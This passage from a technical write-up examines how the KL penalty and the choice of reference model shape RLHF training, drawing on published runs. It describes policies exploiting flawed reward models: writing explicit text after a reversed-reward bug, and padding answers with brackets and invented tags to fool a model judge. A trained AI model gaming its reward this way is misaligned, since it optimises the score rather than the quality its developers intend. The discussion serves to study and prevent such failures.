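Suppose the target is 8 nats and the measured KL is 12. The error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, for example from 0.0300 to 0.0306. A measured KL of 50 nats would produce the same 2% rise. Because of the clipping, β takes at least 35 steps to double, and one unusual batch can't change it much.

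With a fixed β, the policy moves as far from the reference as the reward justifies. With a KL target, a controller adjusts β to keep the KL roughly constant. This can restrain a policy that has found a flaw in the reward model, because β rises as the policy moves away. But it equally restrains a policy that needs to move 12 nats from the reference to correct a real fault in it, because the controller uses only the KL and can't distinguish the two cases.

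Most developers have since returned to fixed coefficients. Lambert traces the adaptive controller to a 2017 version of PPO that doubled or halved β to keep the KL divergence near a target, and notes that TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its own. Open-instruct, the Allen Institute's training code, uses a fixed β of 0.05 and adds the penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

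### Coefficients in published runs

The table lists settings from runs with learned reward models.

| Runs | KL setting |
|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, vivid description | Target of 6 nats |
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerfulness | Target of 10 nats |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | β = 0.03 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | β = 0.1 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | β = 0.02 |
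| Ivison and colleagues, 13-billion-parameter reward models | β = 0.05 |
| Ivison and colleagues, 70-billion-parameter reward models | β = 0.0325 |
| Malik and colleagues (2025), main runs | β = 0.05 |

These values are not directly comparable, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Ivison and colleagues did not normalise their reward models' scores, but they found PPO fairly robust to differences in range. How strict a KL target is also depends on the length of the response. The style tasks had continuations of 24 tokens, so a target of 10 nats allowed about 0.42 nats per token. Over a 500-token answer, the same target would allow 0.02 nats per token.

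Sweeps of the KL coefficient are more informative than individual settings. Ouyang and colleagues had people rate InstructGPT models trained with different coefficients. Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. The useful range was a small part of the range they tried, even though these runs included pretraining updates, which also limit drift.

Ziegler and colleagues printed samples from a policy trained to write positive text without a KL penalty. One continuation reads "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with a plain entropy bonus gave equally broken text. Encouraging variety wasn't enough, and the policy needed a reference that already wrote coherent English.

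The 2025 runs by Malik and colleagues suggest that KL coefficients for learned rewards have stayed in the same range. Practice has changed more for verifiable rewards, and Lambert reports that many recent recipes for them have no KL term. He attributes this partly to verifiable rewards being much less prone to overoptimisation, so these recipes are weak evidence that a pipeline with a learned reward model can also omit the term.

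### InstructGPT with GPT-3 as the reference

PPO made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some standard benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix this by using the pretrained GPT-3 as the KL reference for a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and raising β. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the policy still did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP. The reward-model score also fell substantially, so the penalty was strong enough to affect training.

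Adding pretraining updates to PPO worked much better. These updates raise the probability of ordinary text from GPT-3's training data. The table gives SQuAD scores with worked examples in the prompt. The PPO columns come from the standard runs, which used a supervised reference.

| Model size | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO | PPO with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 58.9 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
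| 175 billion | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |

Adding pretraining updates to PPO did not fully repair the losses on every benchmark. On DROP without worked examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model scored 13.1, and the PPO model with pretraining updates scored 15.2.

At the smaller size, the SFT baseline lost about 12 points on SQuAD without any reinforcement learning. PPO started from a slightly different checkpoint, trained for fewer epochs and with some pretraining data, but the baseline's score suggests that supervised training caused part of the loss. At the larger size, most of the loss appeared only after PPO.

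The GPT-3 reference probably failed because the KL penalty compares the policy with GPT-3 only on the PPO prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. The policy can stay close to GPT-3 on those prompts and still differ from it on a reading test. The researchers concluded that the pretraining data was critical. A better reference may therefore not restore an ability that the PPO prompts never exercise.

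### What an improvement costs

When a poor reference assigns little probability to a good response, the KL penalty on that response is large. Suppose an improved answer adds a 20-token warning about a drug interaction, and the policy assigns each of those tokens a probability of 0.5. If the reference assigns each token a probability of 0.001, the penalty for the warning at β = 0.02 is 0.02 × 20 × log(0.5/0.001) = 2.49. If the reference assigns each one 0.25, the penalty is 0.28.

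The Bradley–Terry formula converts these KL penalties into preference rates. Under the poor reference, the improved answer's extra reward offsets its penalty of 2.49 only if labellers would prefer it to an answer with no penalty at least 92% of the time. Under the better reference, 57% is enough. Many real improvements fall between these two rates, so the penalty would discourage them only under the poor reference.

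The reward model affects this calculation only through its scale. A lower β or a reference trained on demonstrations that include such warnings would reduce the penalty, but more comparisons or a more accurate reward model would not.

### Which faults the penalty preserves

Demonstrations can teach the reference a fault, and the penalty then discourages the policy from unlearning it. Suppose the reference makes a particular mistake in 95% of its answers, and the other 5% are identical except that they lack the mistake. By the closed-form solution, the optimal policy gives the corrected answer half the time if that answer's reward is higher by β × log(0.95/0.05). At β = 1 the required difference is 2.94, which corresponds to labellers preferring the corrected answer 95% of the time. At β = 0.02 it is only 0.06, which corresponds to a preference of about 51.5%.

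At the coefficients used in practice, a KL penalty should therefore preserve a simple habit only if the reward model barely penalizes it. The KL penalty gives more protection to faults that the reference rarely avoids. If only one in a million of the reference's answers is free of the fault, the required lead at β = 0.02 rises to 0.28. These figures describe the ideal optimum, and a PPO run may stop long before reaching it.

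In the summarisation runs by Ziegler and colleagues, the supervised model's inaccurate paraphrasing survived reinforcement learning. Only 8 of 30 Reddit summaries and 19 of 30 news summaries from the supervised model were accurate. After reinforcement learning from that model, the counts were 11 and 20, and differences this small could be chance.

The KL penalty may explain this, but so might starting the policy from the supervised model. The labels may have mattered too. If labellers were mainly checking for copied sentences, as the researchers suspected, the reward model might have given little extra reward for accurate paraphrasing, whichever reference model was used.

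### Why a smaller coefficient is risky

Lowering β reduces the penalty for improvements that take the policy far from the reference, but it also makes the reward model's errors easier to exploit. Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of bad response by 0.5 relative to all others, and the reference produces that kind once in a thousand attempts. Such responses make up 13% of the optimal policy's output at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.05.

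This is a simple case of overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score rises while true quality stalls or falls. The best-known curves come from a 2022 study by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, which used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. As the policy's KL from its starting point grew, the score from the reward model used in training kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose and then fell.

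Ivison and colleagues found that the danger of a low β depends on the reward model. They trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with several values of β and averaged its results over 11 benchmarks. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the average dropped sharply as β shrank, but with a 70-billion-parameter one it was more stable and the best β was lower. A developer with a weak reference may be able to compensate by using a better reward model, which makes a low β safer.

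Some tests can hide the damage from too small a KL penalty. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the lowest β tried, while scores on grade-school mathematics fell. GPT-4 judges the answers in AlpacaEval 2, and it had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward models, so the test was not independent of the reward.

A longer run with the larger reward model showed a similar split. AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving over three passes through the prompts. Mathematics scores peaked after one pass, and scores on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit constraints, peaked after about half a pass. So there may be no single best stopping point, even for one policy and one reward model. The curves plot performance against training steps, so they don't show the KL at which each ability began to decline.

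### Equal KL from different references

A KL of 10 nats is measured from a particular reference, so comparing it across references requires knowing how good each one is. The earlier three-response example, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, illustrates this if we set β separately for each reference so that both optimal policies have a KL of 0.91 nats.

| Reference | β | Good | Adequate | Poor | Average reward |
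|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.07 | under 0.01 | 1.93 |
| Weak | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.96 |

An adaptive controller with a KL target of 0.91 would treat both runs as equally successful, even though one policy gives a good response 93% of the time and the other 22%.

The risk can differ too. If the reward model was trained on another model's responses, the policy may produce responses unlike that training data even when its KL from the reference is zero.

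Staying close to a fluent reference also doesn't make the content acceptable. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the reward but left the policy with an incentive to write natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only those, in readable prose, whatever the prompt. The researchers noticed only after training had finished, because they were asleep while it ran.

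### Weighting the penalty by the reference's certainty

Some errors in a reference come from situations that its training did not cover, where it often spreads its probability over several tokens. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, proposed reducing the penalty at those points. They multiply each token's KL term by

[(H_max − H)/H_max]ᵏ

where H is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution, H_max is the largest entropy possible and k is a setting. The weight is 1 when the reference is certain and 0 when it considers every token equally likely.

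To test the idea, they taught a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise. Most of the difficulty lay in a few "critical tokens", where the model tended to process the longer number as if it were shorter. The model was less certain at these tokens than elsewhere, and a mistake at one of them always led to a wrong answer.

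With the standard penalty, the probability of the correct critical token often rose and then returned to about its initial level. With the weighted penalty, it rose and stayed high, and the policy solved significantly more problems. The advantage held across a wide range of k values.

The method may need adjusting for ordinary language models, because H_max grows with the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the reference is evenly split between two tokens. With 20 possible characters and k = 1, the weight is 0.77. With GPT-2's usual vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it is 0.94, so the penalty is barely reduced. Setting k to 10 would lower the weights to 0.07 and 0.52.

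More seriously, the method doesn't help when the reference is confidently wrong, as Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge. A checkpoint trained for many epochs on flawed demonstrations is likely to be. If it gives a bad token a probability of 0.98, the weight is close to 1 and the penalty stays almost at full strength. The method therefore suits a reference trained on too few examples better than one trained too heavily on flawed ones. The experiment also based its reward on checking answers, so it did not test whether a weaker penalty would let the policy exploit a learned reward model.

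### Reshaping the reward to offset the reference's bias

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, change the reward and leave the reference and the KL penalty unchanged. In their example, the reference model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With these values as rewards and β = 1, the optimal policy still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time, and the user's average value is 1.23. If the developer instead sets the rewards to 0 and 3, the neutral answer's share rises to 69% and the user's average value to 1.69.

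This change triples the gap between the rewards, which, with only two answers, is the same as dividing β by three. It raises the KL from about 0.07 to 1.00 nats. The example also depends heavily on β. At β = 0.02 with the original rewards, the optimal policy would almost never give the slanted answer.

In the full method, Wang and colleagues also limit the reported reward to between 0 and a bound B, to reduce the risk of exploitation. They prove that the best reward under this limit gives B to responses whose value is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The right threshold for each prompt equals the average value that the resulting policy achieves, which one can estimate by sampling responses from the reference.

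For the weak reference in the three-response example, with B = 3 and β = 1, this gives a threshold of 0.88. The good and adequate responses both get a reward of 3, and the poor one gets 0.

| Reward | β | Good | Adequate | Poor | KL (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Threshold | 1 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Original | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

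The threshold reward nearly doubles the average, but almost all of the improvement comes from adequate responses. Keeping the original reward and lowering β gives a higher average at the same KL. This holds in general for a single prompt with an accurate reward, because a policy with the same KL and a higher average reward would score higher on the penalised objective than the closed-form optimum, which is impossible.

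Reshaping the reward is therefore useful because rewards are inaccurate and prompts differ. With the threshold reward, training can multiply the odds between any two responses by at most exp(3), or about 20, however badly the reward model overrates one of them. Lowering β to 0.47 instead multiplies the odds between the good and poor responses by about 70, and an overrated response could gain even more. Setting a separate threshold for each prompt also lets the developer move the policy further from the reference where the reference is biased, without weakening the penalty on every prompt.

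In the experiments, the reshaped reward won or tied more than 66% of comparisons on average against each alternative, with GPT-4 as the judge. Counting ties makes this figure higher than the win rate. The experiments also used the reward to steer a fixed model during generation, not to train a policy. Under PPO, a larger reward for a rare response would have no effect until the policy sampled that response.

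## Replacing, moving or dropping the reference model

If the supervised reference is limiting the policy, a developer can replace it during a project with a newer supervised model, a recent copy of the policy or a combination of several models. Some pipelines have no KL term at all. Each option removes some of the reference's faults from the objective, but also some of the protection it provides.

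### Returning to a supervised model

RLHF projects often run reinforcement learning more than once, as new comparisons arrive. Wu and colleagues started each run from their most recent supervised model and also used it as the KL reference, even when an RL policy was their best model. They considered using the previous RL policy for both roles, but decided against it because reinforcement learning was reducing the policy's entropy in unhelpful ways. At one point the model strongly favoured book summaries that began "[X] reflects".

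To see how such a habit could grow, suppose 5% of the supervised model's summaries begin this way, the reward model overrates them by 0.06, and β is 0.02. The closed-form optimum multiplies their odds by exp(0.06/0.02), or about 20, so after one run about 51% of summaries begin this way. If that policy becomes the next reference, the odds grow 20-fold again and the share reaches 96%. If the next run uses the supervised model as its reference instead, the share stays at 51%.

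A run that restarts from a supervised model could still benefit from what the previous policy learned, through new comparisons of that policy's responses. Wu and colleagues also retrained the supervised model as demonstrations accumulated. The main drawback of restarting is that each run has to relearn the earlier improvements.

The evidence for this choice is thin. It comes from a short appendix remark without measurements, and the alternative would have changed both the starting policy and the reference at once. Wu and colleagues called for further investigation.

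### Resetting the reference during a run

Periodic resets do what Wu and colleagues decided against. The best-known example is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) at NVIDIA. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, describe the procedure:

1. Train with a KL penalty relative to a frozen reference.
2. Track the KL, the entropy, the length of responses and the scores on held-out problems.
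3. When the scores stop improving or fall, copy the current policy's weights into the reference.
4. Clear the optimiser's stored state, which includes running averages of past gradients.
5. Continue training from the same policy, changing the data or settings if necessary.

If every round converges fully, resets have the same effect as a smaller β. Let π₀ be the original reference and πₖ the policy at the end of round k. The first round ends at π₁ ∝ π₀ exp(r/β), where ∝ means that the two sides are equal after rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. The second round uses π₁ as its reference, so

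π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ exp(2r/β)

Each further round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After n rounds with the same reward and β, the policy is

πₙ ∝ π₀ exp(nr/β)

This is the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a coefficient of β/n.

The table applies the formula to the weak reference in the three-response example, with β = 1.

| Rounds completed | Good | Adequate | Poor | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
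|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 3.12 |

Resets can therefore overcome a weak reference without a large KL in any one round. But the KL reported during training never exceeds 0.23 nats, even though the policy ends up 3.12 nats from where it began. A developer who uses resets should save the original reference and keep measuring the KL from it.

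Resets also remove the fixed limit on how far the policy can follow an inaccurate reward model. In the earlier example of a rare response that the reward model overrates by 0.5, one round at β = 0.1 raises that response to 13% of the policy's output, and a second round after a reset raises it to 96%.

### When the rounds do not converge

Real training stops before reaching the optimum, so each round leaves an error. Let eₖ(x, y) be the logarithm of the policy's actual probability for a response at the end of round k, divided by the probability that full convergence would have given it. The errors then add up:

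πₙ ∝ π₀ exp(nr/β + e₁ + … + eₙ)

Some errors are harmless. If each round goes half as far as it should, n rounds have the effect of n/2. Accidental preferences are a bigger problem. Suppose each round doubles the odds of an opening phrase. After five rounds the odds are 32 times higher, and a phrase that began 2% of responses now begins about 40%. With a fixed reference, the KL penalty would keep pushing against this change, but after a reset the new reference already includes it.

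Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, proved a guarantee that holds if the errors are small enough. Let T be the number of rounds and C the average number of samples the original model needs to produce one of the best responses. If the KL between the policy and its target is at most 1/(64CT² log(eT)) at the end of every round, the final average reward is within β log(2C)/T of the best possible. With C = 6 and T = 10, the permitted KL is about 0.000008 nats. On at least 72% of prompts, every policy in the sequence is also at least half as likely as the original model to give a best response.

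That condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so looser training could still work. The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct. It guarantees progress towards whatever the reward ranks highest, and with a learned reward model that may be a response that the model mistakenly scores too highly.

### NVIDIA's results

Liu and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to write out its reasoning. They trained it further using GRPO with verifiable rewards and a KL coefficient of only 0.0001. The training used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

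The first of eight successive runs ended with unstable training and falling validation scores. After a reset, the second used the same settings and the scores rose again. Later runs added instruction-following data, penalised answers that failed to stop, temporarily doubled the number of sampled answers per prompt and finally allowed longer answers. The trained model's average scores were 14.7% higher than the original's in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% in logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the original model put its answers in the wrong tags even on easy problems.

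When the team extended the first run without the first reset, its score on programming problems from the Codeforces website dropped sharply. However, each reset both replaced the reference model and cleared the optimiser's state, so the comparison can't show which change restored progress.

Liu and colleagues suggested that the KL term had come to dominate the loss. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, offers the same explanation and gives the KL part of each token's update as β(π_ref/π − 1). With β at 0.0001, the KL part is at most 0.0001 in size for any token that the policy has made more likely. It reaches 1, a typical size for the reward part, only when a token is about 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference. The KL term could still matter if the rewards' effects mostly cancel out across answers, but the optimiser may have been just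 as important.

Liu and colleagues also took two steps to preserve entropy that Wu and colleagues did not report. They sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and raised PPO's upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster. These differences may explain why resets worked for Liu's team but looked unpromising to Wu's, although nobody has directly compared the two settings.

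### Resets compared with a smaller or falling β

If resets only lowered the effective β, a developer could lower β directly and keep the original reference. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this on the Reddit summarisation task in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In place of human judgement, they used an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to label 278,496 pairs of summaries from each supervised model. They then trained a second reward model on the labels and used only that one for reinforcement learning. This let them use the gold model's scores as the measure of true quality throughout training.

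The algorithm was a variant of GRPO. In the runs with resets, the reference model changed every 200 gradient steps. The table shows how often the gold model rated the policy's summary above the one in the dataset.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
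| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets improved three of the models by 8 to 16 points and made no real difference to the fourth. The team tuned β separately for the two methods, and the values with resets were several times larger. For Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the results with resets.

They then tried lowering the KL coefficient during training with Pythia 1B. They kept the original reference and set the coefficient to β/i in the i-th block of training. By the formula above, each block then has the same optimum as the corresponding round of resets. The falling coefficient did better than a constant one but worse than resets.

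Another comparison suggests that resets do more than speed up training. A run with β = 0.3 and resets should eventually match a run with β = 0.06 and no resets. After 1,200 steps, the two policies scored fairly similarly on the reward model used in training, but the gold model rated the policy with resets much higher, because the other policy had exploited the training reward model's errors more.

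Ackermann and colleagues explain this by the shape of the reward around each policy. At a sharp peak, a small change to the weights causes a large fall in reward. They argue that such peaks are often errors in the reward model, because the true quality of similar responses should not differ so much. In their runs, the gradient grew just after each reset and shrank once the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the policy moved to a flatter region, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. The next round started from that region, and its KL penalty kept the policy nearby. Gradually lowering β also lets the policy move further, but the penalty still measures the distance from the original supervised model.

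The measurements fit this account, but the proof covers a simplified policy with continuous actions instead of tokens, and it doesn't rule out a flat region where the reward model is wrong. Timing matters in practice because accuracy improved only after the reward had stopped rising. Longer rounds generally worked better, though they took more compute.

Results were mixed on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions for which GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results.

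| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No KL penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |

These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and the team selected an early stopping point, so resets may have had too little time to help. Resets did best relative to the other methods when the reward model was most accurate. They are therefore worth testing against a fixed reference, but the summarisation results alone don't justify making them the default.

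### How a fixed reference can lose a good response

Huang and colleagues give a different reason for resets, one that applies even when the reward is perfect. Reinforcement learning can make the best response less likely while the average reward rises, which they call coverage collapse.

For example, suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.17, the second-best has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.50, and 33 others have a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.01 each. The average reward is 0.62. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, changes each response's logit in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That product is 0.17 × 0.38 = 0.065 for the best response and 0.50 × 0.28 = 0.14 for the second-best. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the second-best response has gained probability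 and the best has lost some.

Huang and colleagues proved that training can make the best response exponentially rare. Training then makes almost no progress for a very long time, even though the original model gave that response at least one time in six. A KL penalty relative to the original model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a large improvement counteracts the decline only after most of the damage has occurred. Resetting the reference to the current policy each round allows β to be large every time, which keeps each target close to the current policy and makes it easier to reach.

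The demonstration of this effect used a small constructed problem, not a language model, and the full guarantees cover a simplified family of policies. Coverage collapse is therefore a possible cause of a stalled run, but it's not yet an established explanation for what happens in RLHF. One can check for it by sampling many responses per prompt.

### Using several references

A developer may have one fluent model and another that handles a rare but important kind of request. There are two simple ways to use both as references, and they behave quite differently.

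One is to charge a separate KL penalty for each model. With coefficients β₁ and β₂ that add up to β, the optimal policy is

π* ∝ π₁^(β₁/β) π₂^(β₂/β) exp(r/β)

This multiplies the references' probabilities together, so a very low probability from either one can nearly rule out a response. If one reference gives a response a probability of 0.3 and the other gives it one in a million, the combined value with equal coefficients is about 0.0005 before rescaling.

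The other way is to average the two models' probabilities for each whole response and use the average as the reference. In the same case, the average is about 0.15. The average is always at least half the higher of the two probabilities, so the penalty on any response is at most β log 2, or about 0.69β, more than it would be with only the model that gives that response the higher probability.

The table compares the optimal policies for the strong and weak references at β = 1.

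| Reference | Good | Adequate | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong only | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Weak only | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Separate penalties, equal coefficients | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Averaging the two reference models suits a developer who wants to keep any useful behaviour that at least one of them has. A separate penalty for each model is better for avoiding anything that either would rarely write. Averaging also keeps more of each model's faults, so training depends more on the reward model to remove them. Both methods require another model in memory.

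The same reasoning applies to choosing a single reference. A model can have high average quality but lack a behaviour that only a few prompts require. For example, a customer-support model might answer 99% of requests well but never pass an urgent case to a person. A model that answers slightly less well but sometimes passes on urgent cases would probably be the better reference, because the reward can raise a small probability much more easily than a negligible one.

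### The reference in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model and doesn't need to sample from the policy, but it still needs a reference. Let m be the logarithm of the policy's probability for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one, and let m_ref be the same difference for the reference. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(β(m − m_ref))

Training raises m, and the strength of each update is proportional to σ(−β(m − m_ref)). If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, this factor starts at 0.5 and falls as the policy comes to favour the preferred response more strongly than the reference does.

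This causes a problem when the reference is pessimistic about a pair, meaning it gives the rejected response the higher probability. Suppose m_ref is −40, which is plausible for long responses, and β is 0.1. The loss measures progress relative to the reference, so by the time the policy has raised m to −10, the strength of the update has fallen to 0.05 and learning from this pair has nearly stopped. But users see responses drawn from the policy alone, and it is still about 22,000 times more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one.

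This follows correctly from DPO's mathematics and protects the reference's preferences in the same way as a KL penalty under PPO. A developer could treat m_ref as zero on pessimistic pairs, which would raise the update's strength in the example to 0.73, but a mislabelled pair would then also push the policy harder away from a reference that was right.

A better reference reduces the need for such a correction. When the model that wrote the responses isn't available, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using it as the reference. This fine-tuning raises the probability that the reference assigns to those responses.

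Resetting the reference has helped DPO less than GRPO. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation runs, resets changed DPO's score by less than two points for every model, and sometimes lowered it. They suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose sharp errors the policy could learn to avoid. Huang and colleagues add that an online version of DPO, which samples new responses from the policy but keeps the original reference, can suffer the same coverage collapse as REINFORCE.

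### Dropping the KL term

Without a KL term, the developer doesn't need to run a reference model during training, and training can move the policy as far as the reward favors. Whether to drop the term depends mostly on how the reward can fail.

A reliable checker removes the main reason for using a reference model. A learned reward model is less reliable on responses unlike its training data, but a program that compares an answer with the known solution is equally accurate however unusual the reasoning. Checking answers this way also gives some protection against incoherent text, since a model that writes nonsense rarely reaches the right answer.

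Ackermann and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In some runs a program checked the answer. In others, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct judged it and was given the correct solution. Both kinds of run gave up to 3 points for correct formatting and up to 2 for a correct answer. The table shows true accuracy on the test problems.

| Training | 0.5B policy, program | 1.5B policy, program | 0.5B policy, model as judge | 1.5B policy, model as judge |
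|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No KL penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Fixed reference | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

When the program checked the outputs, the KL penalty made the small model worse and didn't improve the larger one. When the judge scored them, removing the penalty was disastrous for the larger model. Some policies learned to add many brackets and invented tags, which got them undeservedly high scores from the judge. The team didn't tune the KL coefficient for these runs, so a smaller penalty might have done less harm in the program-checked ones.

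Even with a checker, the policy can lose entropy. Liu and colleagues saw entropy drop sharply early in training when they used GRPO without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty helped, as did the looser clipping limit. They suggested that removing the KL term makes more sense when training starts from a pretrained model than from a fine-tuned model, like theirs, that already reasons coherently.

A developer with a checker can also compare the policy with the reference only on correct responses, using CoKL, a penalty introduced in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Suppose the reference solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and is wrong in the other 60%. Methods A and B then make up 75% and 25% of its correct answers. A policy that always succeeds and keeps those shares has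 a CoKL of zero, whereas the ordinary KL would be 0.92 nats. If the policy uses method A 99% of the time, CoKL rises to 0.60. The policy can therefore stop making the reference's mistakes without penalty, but is penalised for abandoning one of the reference's working methods. CoKL requires a reference that is sometimes right and a checker that can identify its correct responses.

In the AlpacaFarm runs, which used a learned reward model, policies trained without a KL penalty had win rates 4 to 9 percentage points lower than those trained with a fixed reference. A developer who removes the reference in this setting therefore needs another way to limit exploitation of the reward model.

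Ackermann and colleagues proposed penalising the size of the gradient directly. At each step, they compute the gradient, move the weights slightly along it and compute the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows which direction leads to a flatter region, and they add a multiple of it to the update. Without any KL term, this gave win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% on AlpacaFarm, higher than with a fixed reference at all three sizes. With the most accurate of three 1.5B reward models, though, resets did better, at 42.4% against 40.2%. The extra computation takes little time compared with generating responses. The method is a promising alternative, but it still assumes that a reward model's serious errors are sharp.

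### Reinforcement learning without SFT

Dropping the reference and skipping SFT are separate decisions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, is the best-known model trained without a supervised stage. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, rewarding correct answers and the required format. The model became far better at mathematics and learned to write long chains of reasoning. But its answers were often hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek started the training of its main model, R1, with a small set of supervised examples.

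This showed that SFT isn't necessary when a strong pretrained model sometimes solves the problems and a program can check its answers. It also showed that the demonstrations had been teaching the model to write clearly, which a reward for correct answers did little to encourage.

R1-Zero is weaker evidence for training without a reference, because Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek's procedures among those that combine a KL penalty with periodic resets. In a run without SFT, the pretrained model can serve as the first reference, which allows a wide range of behaviour because that model hasn't yet learned a single style of answer.

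Resets can't supply abilities that the starting model lacks, either. After all eight runs, Liu and colleagues' model had still made little progress on some kinds of puzzle. They thought it lacked the necessary skills or knowledge, and suggested fine-tuning on more data before reinforcement learning.

### Current practice

Developers disagree on what to do with the reference model. The table groups published recipes according to the descriptions in Huang et al. and Ackermann et al.

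| Treatment of the reference | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed | InstructGPT, Tulu 3 |
| KL penalty with periodic resets | DeepSeek's GRPO recipes, ProRL and its successors |
| Recent policy as the reference inside the loss | Kimi K1.5, Kimi K2, some versions of KARL |
| No KL term | DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, GLM-4.5, OLMo 3 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi models have no explicit KL penalty in their loss. Training instead pushes β log(π/π_recent) towards each response's reward minus the average reward, where π_recent is the latest copy of the policy. If β is 0.5, a response that scores 0.5 above the average should become about 2.7 times as likely. This target limits how far the policy moves in each round, much as a penalty would, which explains why Ackermann and colleagues count Kimi K2 among the models that kept KL regularisation.

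Most of these recipes date from 2025. KARL, a method for training knowledge agents, and BroRL, a successor to ProRL, are from 2026. Both use a moving reference in at least some versions. Two recipes are too few to establish a trend, and companies that don't publish their recipes may do something else.

The type of reward matters more than how recent a recipe is when deciding which one to follow. GLM-4.5 and OLMo 3 dropped the KL term for tasks with rule-based rewards. A developer who also trains on open-ended requests could drop the term for mathematics and keep a reference model for the prompts that a learned reward model scores.

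## Testing whether the supervised stage caused a fault

When a final model has a fault, a developer can retrain the supervised checkpoint, repeat the pipeline and see whether the fault goes away. This can show that the checkpoint contributed, but not how, because the new checkpoint changes the starting policy, the KL reference and usually the reward model at once.

Knowing which role caused the fault is useful because some fixes take more work than others. Changing the reference means loading a different model, while a new reward model may require tens of thousands of new comparisons. A few quick measurements can often narrow down the causes before any retraining.

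### Symptoms and cheap tests

| Symptom | How the checkpoint could cause it | Rival causes | Cheapest distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|---|
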